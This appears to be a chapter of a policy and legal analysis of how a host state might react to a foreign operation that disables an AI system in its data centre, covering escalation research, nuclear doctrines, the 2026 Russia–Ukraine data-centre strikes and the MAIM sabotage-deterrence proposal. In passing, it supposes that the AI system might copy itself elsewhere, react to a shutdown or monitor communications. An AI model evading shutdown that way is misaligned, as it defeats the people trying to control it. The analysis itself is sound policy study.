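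## Could the host state take the operation for an act of war?

A host state might respond with force even to a lawful disabling operation. Whether the operation counts as an armed attack determines what the host may legally do in response, but its leaders may have to decide within hours, before they know who acted or why. They will also consider what they have lost, what might happen next and how much they trust the acting state.

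### The first hours

Suppose the power cut in the worked case sets off cooling failure alarms in several halls and takes 40,000 customers offline, and the tax office calls its minister. The cause could be an electrical fault, criminals, the AI system itself or a foreign government. Engineers may need days to rule out the innocent explanations, especially if the records they need were on the damaged control equipment.

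Governments have been wrong before about who was behind an intrusion. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, partly because some of the traffic came through the Middle East. The intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

Even if the host identifies the acting state, it can't see the purpose of the operation. Cutting the power to stop one AI system looks the same from inside the building as cutting it to damage the economy or to blind the host before an invasion. The host's leaders will therefore judge the purpose by what else the acting state is doing. During a border dispute or a large military exercise, they may well assume that an attack is beginning.

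The host government also has to consider what it has lost. Its defence ministry may rent machines in the same data centre, or the data centre may hold much of the country's AI computing. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that very large AI campuses will become strategic targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that data centres are hard to defend because they are large and immobile, and hard to replace because building them takes so much money and labour.

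The targeted stop is less alarming because the host government may not notice it. One customer's machines stop, and the company may assume a fault caused it. The danger arises if investigators later find foreign software on the network. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan explains that states often enter one another's networks for defensive reasons, but that the victim can't easily tell such an intrusion from preparation for an attack.

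A host that has already received a request about attacks on hospitals can infer, as soon as the machines stop, who probably stopped them and why. If it refused the request, however, it may take the operation as punishment.

### What governments have threatened

Governments have mostly been vague about when they would answer a cyber operation with force. In its 2011 international strategy for cyberspace, the United States reserved the right to use all necessary means, including military ones, against hostile acts in cyberspace. NATO announced in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual-defence clause, Article 5, but said its council would decide case by case. It added in 2021 that several lesser operations might together amount to an armed attack. The United States and Japan agreed in 2019 that a cyberattack could trigger their defence treaty in certain circumstances.

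Some nuclear doctrines could also apply. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that under the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. The review itself reserved nuclear weapons for extreme circumstances, which could include significant non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure, but that passage did not name cyberattacks. Russia's doctrine, published in 2020 and revised in 2024, allows a nuclear response to an attack on government or military sites if their loss would disrupt the country's nuclear forces. It does not specify the means of attack.

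China has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Its 2015 military strategy says China will counterattack if attacked, but doesn't specify when a cyber operation would count as an attack.

None of these statements clearly covers a commercial data centre that hosts a tax office. But a state that disabled one in a nuclear-armed country would have to be sure that the building did not also host military warning or command systems. Governments keep their thresholds vague to stop attackers from calculating how much damage they can do without provoking a military response, but this also stops a state that wants to avoid a war from calculating it.

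### What the studies found

War games and surveys mostly suggest that leaders and the public hold back after cyber operations. In *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017), Jacquelyn Schneider reviewed strategic war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. She reported that players hesitated to respond with force even to cyberattacks with serious effects.

For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Schneider then ran survey experiments on the American public, varying how an attack was carried out and what it did. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. If leaders think similarly, the strike would carry a greater risk of escalation than the power cut, even if both ruined the same hardware.

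Deaths seem to weaken this restraint. Ryan Shandler and colleagues surveyed 2,585 people in the United States, Britain and Israel for *A Fragile Public Preference for Cyber Strikes* (2021). Respondents generally preferred cyber retaliation to conventional strikes, but that preference collapsed among those who watched a simulated news report of a deadly cyberattack. A power cut that stopped an ambulance service might therefore provoke a much stronger reaction than one that delayed tax returns.

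Uncertainty can also encourage restraint. Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin found in *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023) that Americans supported retaliation less when they were unsure who was responsible. This makes secrecy tempting for the acting state, but secrecy protects it only while the host is unsure who acted. A host that finds out for itself has more reason to suspect a hostile purpose.

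For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran the largest of these war games, in which 580 players managed a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a cyber weapon against the rival's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems were vulnerable. The results point to a different risk, because confidence in their own cyber weapon encouraged teams to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Fear of being vulnerable was less dangerous and did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first.

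States have also shown restraint in practice, with exceptions. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. American prosecutors later accused hackers working for Iran of flooding the websites of 46 financial institutions, and many analysts regard those attacks as retaliation. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. But in May 2019, when Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, Israel bombed a building in Gaza from which it said Hamas was conducting cyberattacks.

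This evidence is reassuring about the targeted stop and less so about the power cut. But it comes from surveys of people who don't make military decisions and from war games in which players face no real losses. None of the studies covered AI infrastructure, where leaders may believe that much more is at stake. If a government thinks that the country with the best AI will dominate the others, a six-month delay may seem like a permanent defeat. It may also fear that a second operation will follow unless it responds at once.

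*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states may fight a preventive war if they expect AI to let a rival take control of them, particularly if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it that way. A host that knows this may suspect that the story about hospitals is a pretext for slowing its AI industry.

### Russia and Ukraine hit each other's data centres

In the autumn of 2026, Russia and Ukraine each attacked the other's data centres. They had been at war for more than four and a half years, so the attacks don't show how a country at peace with its neighbour would react.

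Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications increased from mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, saw this as a search for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*. On 25 September a strike damaged a Datagroup data centre in Kyiv, but the company said its services continued from backup sites. A strike the next day shut down a Cosmonova centre, interrupting several television channels (Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026)).

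Russia's defence ministry justified the strikes on military grounds, saying that the Omega Telecom and Kyivstar data centres had supplied fast internet to Ukraine's armed forces (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). On 6 October it named four more centres that it said served the Ukrainian military, according to *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

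Ukraine responded on 8 October with drones that set fire to a data centre in the town of Sasovo belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and shut it down completely. Nobody was hurt, but the outages affected a bank, a mobile operator and the state railways. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the Russians had been hitting Ukraine's data centres and still were, and added, "We hit back." Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that Russia had by then damaged or destroyed centres belonging to at least eight companies.

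Drones hit two more Yandex centres over the next three days. Customers in dozens of Russian cities and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia could not order taxis or use banking services, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). Ukraine had been attacking infrastructure important to large Russian businesses for months but had not attacked their data centres before, according to Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026).

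Zelensky's explanation is politically clear, but it is legally incomplete because the law of armed conflict forbids attacking civilian property in retaliation. Ukraine would also have to show that each building was a military objective. Russia's explanation does address that test, but a ministry's statement does not prove that a building served the army.

Russia did not apply its own reasoning to the Ukrainian strikes. Rodion Miroshnik, an ambassador-at-large at the Russian foreign ministry, called them terrorist and said that Ukraine was trying to make Russians' lives unbearable, according to Lenta.ru's *Атаки ВСУ на российские дата-центры назвали террористическими* (2026). The Kremlin's spokesman said that Yandex was urgently dealing with the damage and that the government was discussing the damage but not yet compensation (Argumenty i Fakty's *Песков: «Яндекс» экстренно принимает меры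 по устранению последствий атак* (2026)).

By 23 October Ukraine had also hit a centre belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte. *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (Euronews, 2026) reports that experts thought repairs could take months or years. The damage to AI may last longest. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with American-designed chips that Russia can't easily replace. Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity, according to *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026).

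The exchange suggests that a victim may retaliate against the same kind of target. An acting state with large data centres of its own would have to expect this. The exchange is weak evidence about whether a power cut would start a war, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war. The Gulf strikes of March 2026 have the same limitation.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could make such operations less surprising by announcing beforehand that they are ready to carry them out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this proposal *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, or risks losing control of a very powerful system, its rivals will sabotage the project. Knowing this should deter every state from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors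 believe the major powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are so easy to attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of increasingly severe acts: spying, covert sabotage such as degrading a model's training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical attacks on them, and wider hostilities. The paper argues that states should explain this ladder to one another in advance, and that each side's readiness to sabotage must be "common knowledge", so that nobody misreads a cyberattack and escalates needlessly. If a data centre's cooling system failed, the host government would then recognise a limited move against one project, not the start of a general war.

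The argument is plausible between two governments that have discussed their limits in detail. It is less convincing for covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend because it leaves few traces and causes little diplomatic trouble. A state can't recognise a limited signal if it does not know that anyone sent one. Common knowledge could also make misreading more likely, since a government that expects sabotage may suspect it when a cooling pump fails by accident.

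The ladder also puts deleting code on the same rung as attacking a data centre's power supply. A host state that relied on the ladder might respond to a targeted deletion as if it were an attack on the power supply.

Wildeford and Delaney's first objection is that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. A MAIM co-author replied in the comments that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would be a red line, and that rivals would probably have months to notice and disrupt it. This red line helps only if rivals can see what is happening inside the developer's facilities and agree on when the research has become fully automated.

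Their second objection is that AI projects may be too *resilient*. A state can rebuild a data centre, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. The autumn strikes partly support both sides. The damage to Yandex shows how vulnerable above-ground data centres are to drones, but Datagroup kept its services running from backups. The strikes also show that vulnerable states do not always hold back, although neither country was close to superintelligence and both were already fighting.

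The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate to missile strikes. If a cyberattack fails to stop the project, the next step is a physical attack, and the victim may threaten nuclear retaliation against either. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case China's threat of sabotage would not be credible. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want states to develop better cyber options so that nobody needs missiles, and to build large AI data centres far from cities in case someone fires missiles anyway.

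Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage. They think such a world is stable only if states can see into and disrupt one another's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign governments, which is hard to maintain.

MAIM would help little in the worked case, because it is meant for rival governments that could choose to stop their AI projects, and the host state never chose to run the system in its data centre. Its most useful idea for the host and the acting state is inspection, because a host that has let foreign experts check a building is less likely to misunderstand a later operation there.

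### Making the two remote acts less alarming

*Prior notice* removes doubt about who acted and gives the host time to check the claim. In June 2025 Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar in response to American strikes on its nuclear sites. Nobody died, and President Trump thanked Iran for the notice and announced a ceasefire within hours. Notice is riskier before an operation against an AI system because, unlike an air base, the system might copy itself elsewhere, and the host might block the operation.

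For the targeted stop, the acting state could call the host as it sends the command. This gives the AI system no advance warning, and the host still learns of the operation before it finds the intruder's software. An earlier call is justified for the power cut, because even ten minutes' notice would help the engineers limit the damage. The call should go over a line the AI system can't monitor. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to set up a direct line for cyber incidents, but many pairs of states have nothing similar.

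*Public legal reasons* show the host how far the acting state thinks it may go. A state that pleads necessity for stopping twelve named machines can't easily justify attacking a thirteenth later for another purpose. But other governments can cite the same reasons in the future, perhaps against the acting state. Publicity can also make restraint harder for the host. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson shows that rival governments have often kept quiet about each other's covert operations because public knowledge would have increased the pressure to retaliate. The acting state may therefore do better to give the host its legal reasons privately first and publish them once both governments have had time to prepare.

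*Reversible effects* give the host less reason to retaliate, which is another reason to pause the machines rather than wipe them. But a careless technician or a thief could restart a paused system. If the acting state keeps its access to prevent this, the host may see that as a continuing intrusion. In the power cut, it takes longer to stop the servers before the cooling, which gives the system more time to react.

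*Shared evidence* can show that the operation had a limited purpose. Hospital logs reveal little about how the acting state got in, but they may contain patients' data that someone would have to remove first. Details of the intrusion are riskier to share, because the host could use them to find other foreign access to its networks. A hostile host may still call the evidence forged, so the acting state might let a laboratory that both governments trust examine the machines.

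An *offer to repair* costs the acting state money and may look like an admission of guilt. States can reduce that appearance by paying without accepting liability. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. China never accepted the American explanation, but the two governments negotiated a settlement. After a power cut, new servers and engineers to install them might help more than money, because the host may worry most about how long it will be without its data centre.
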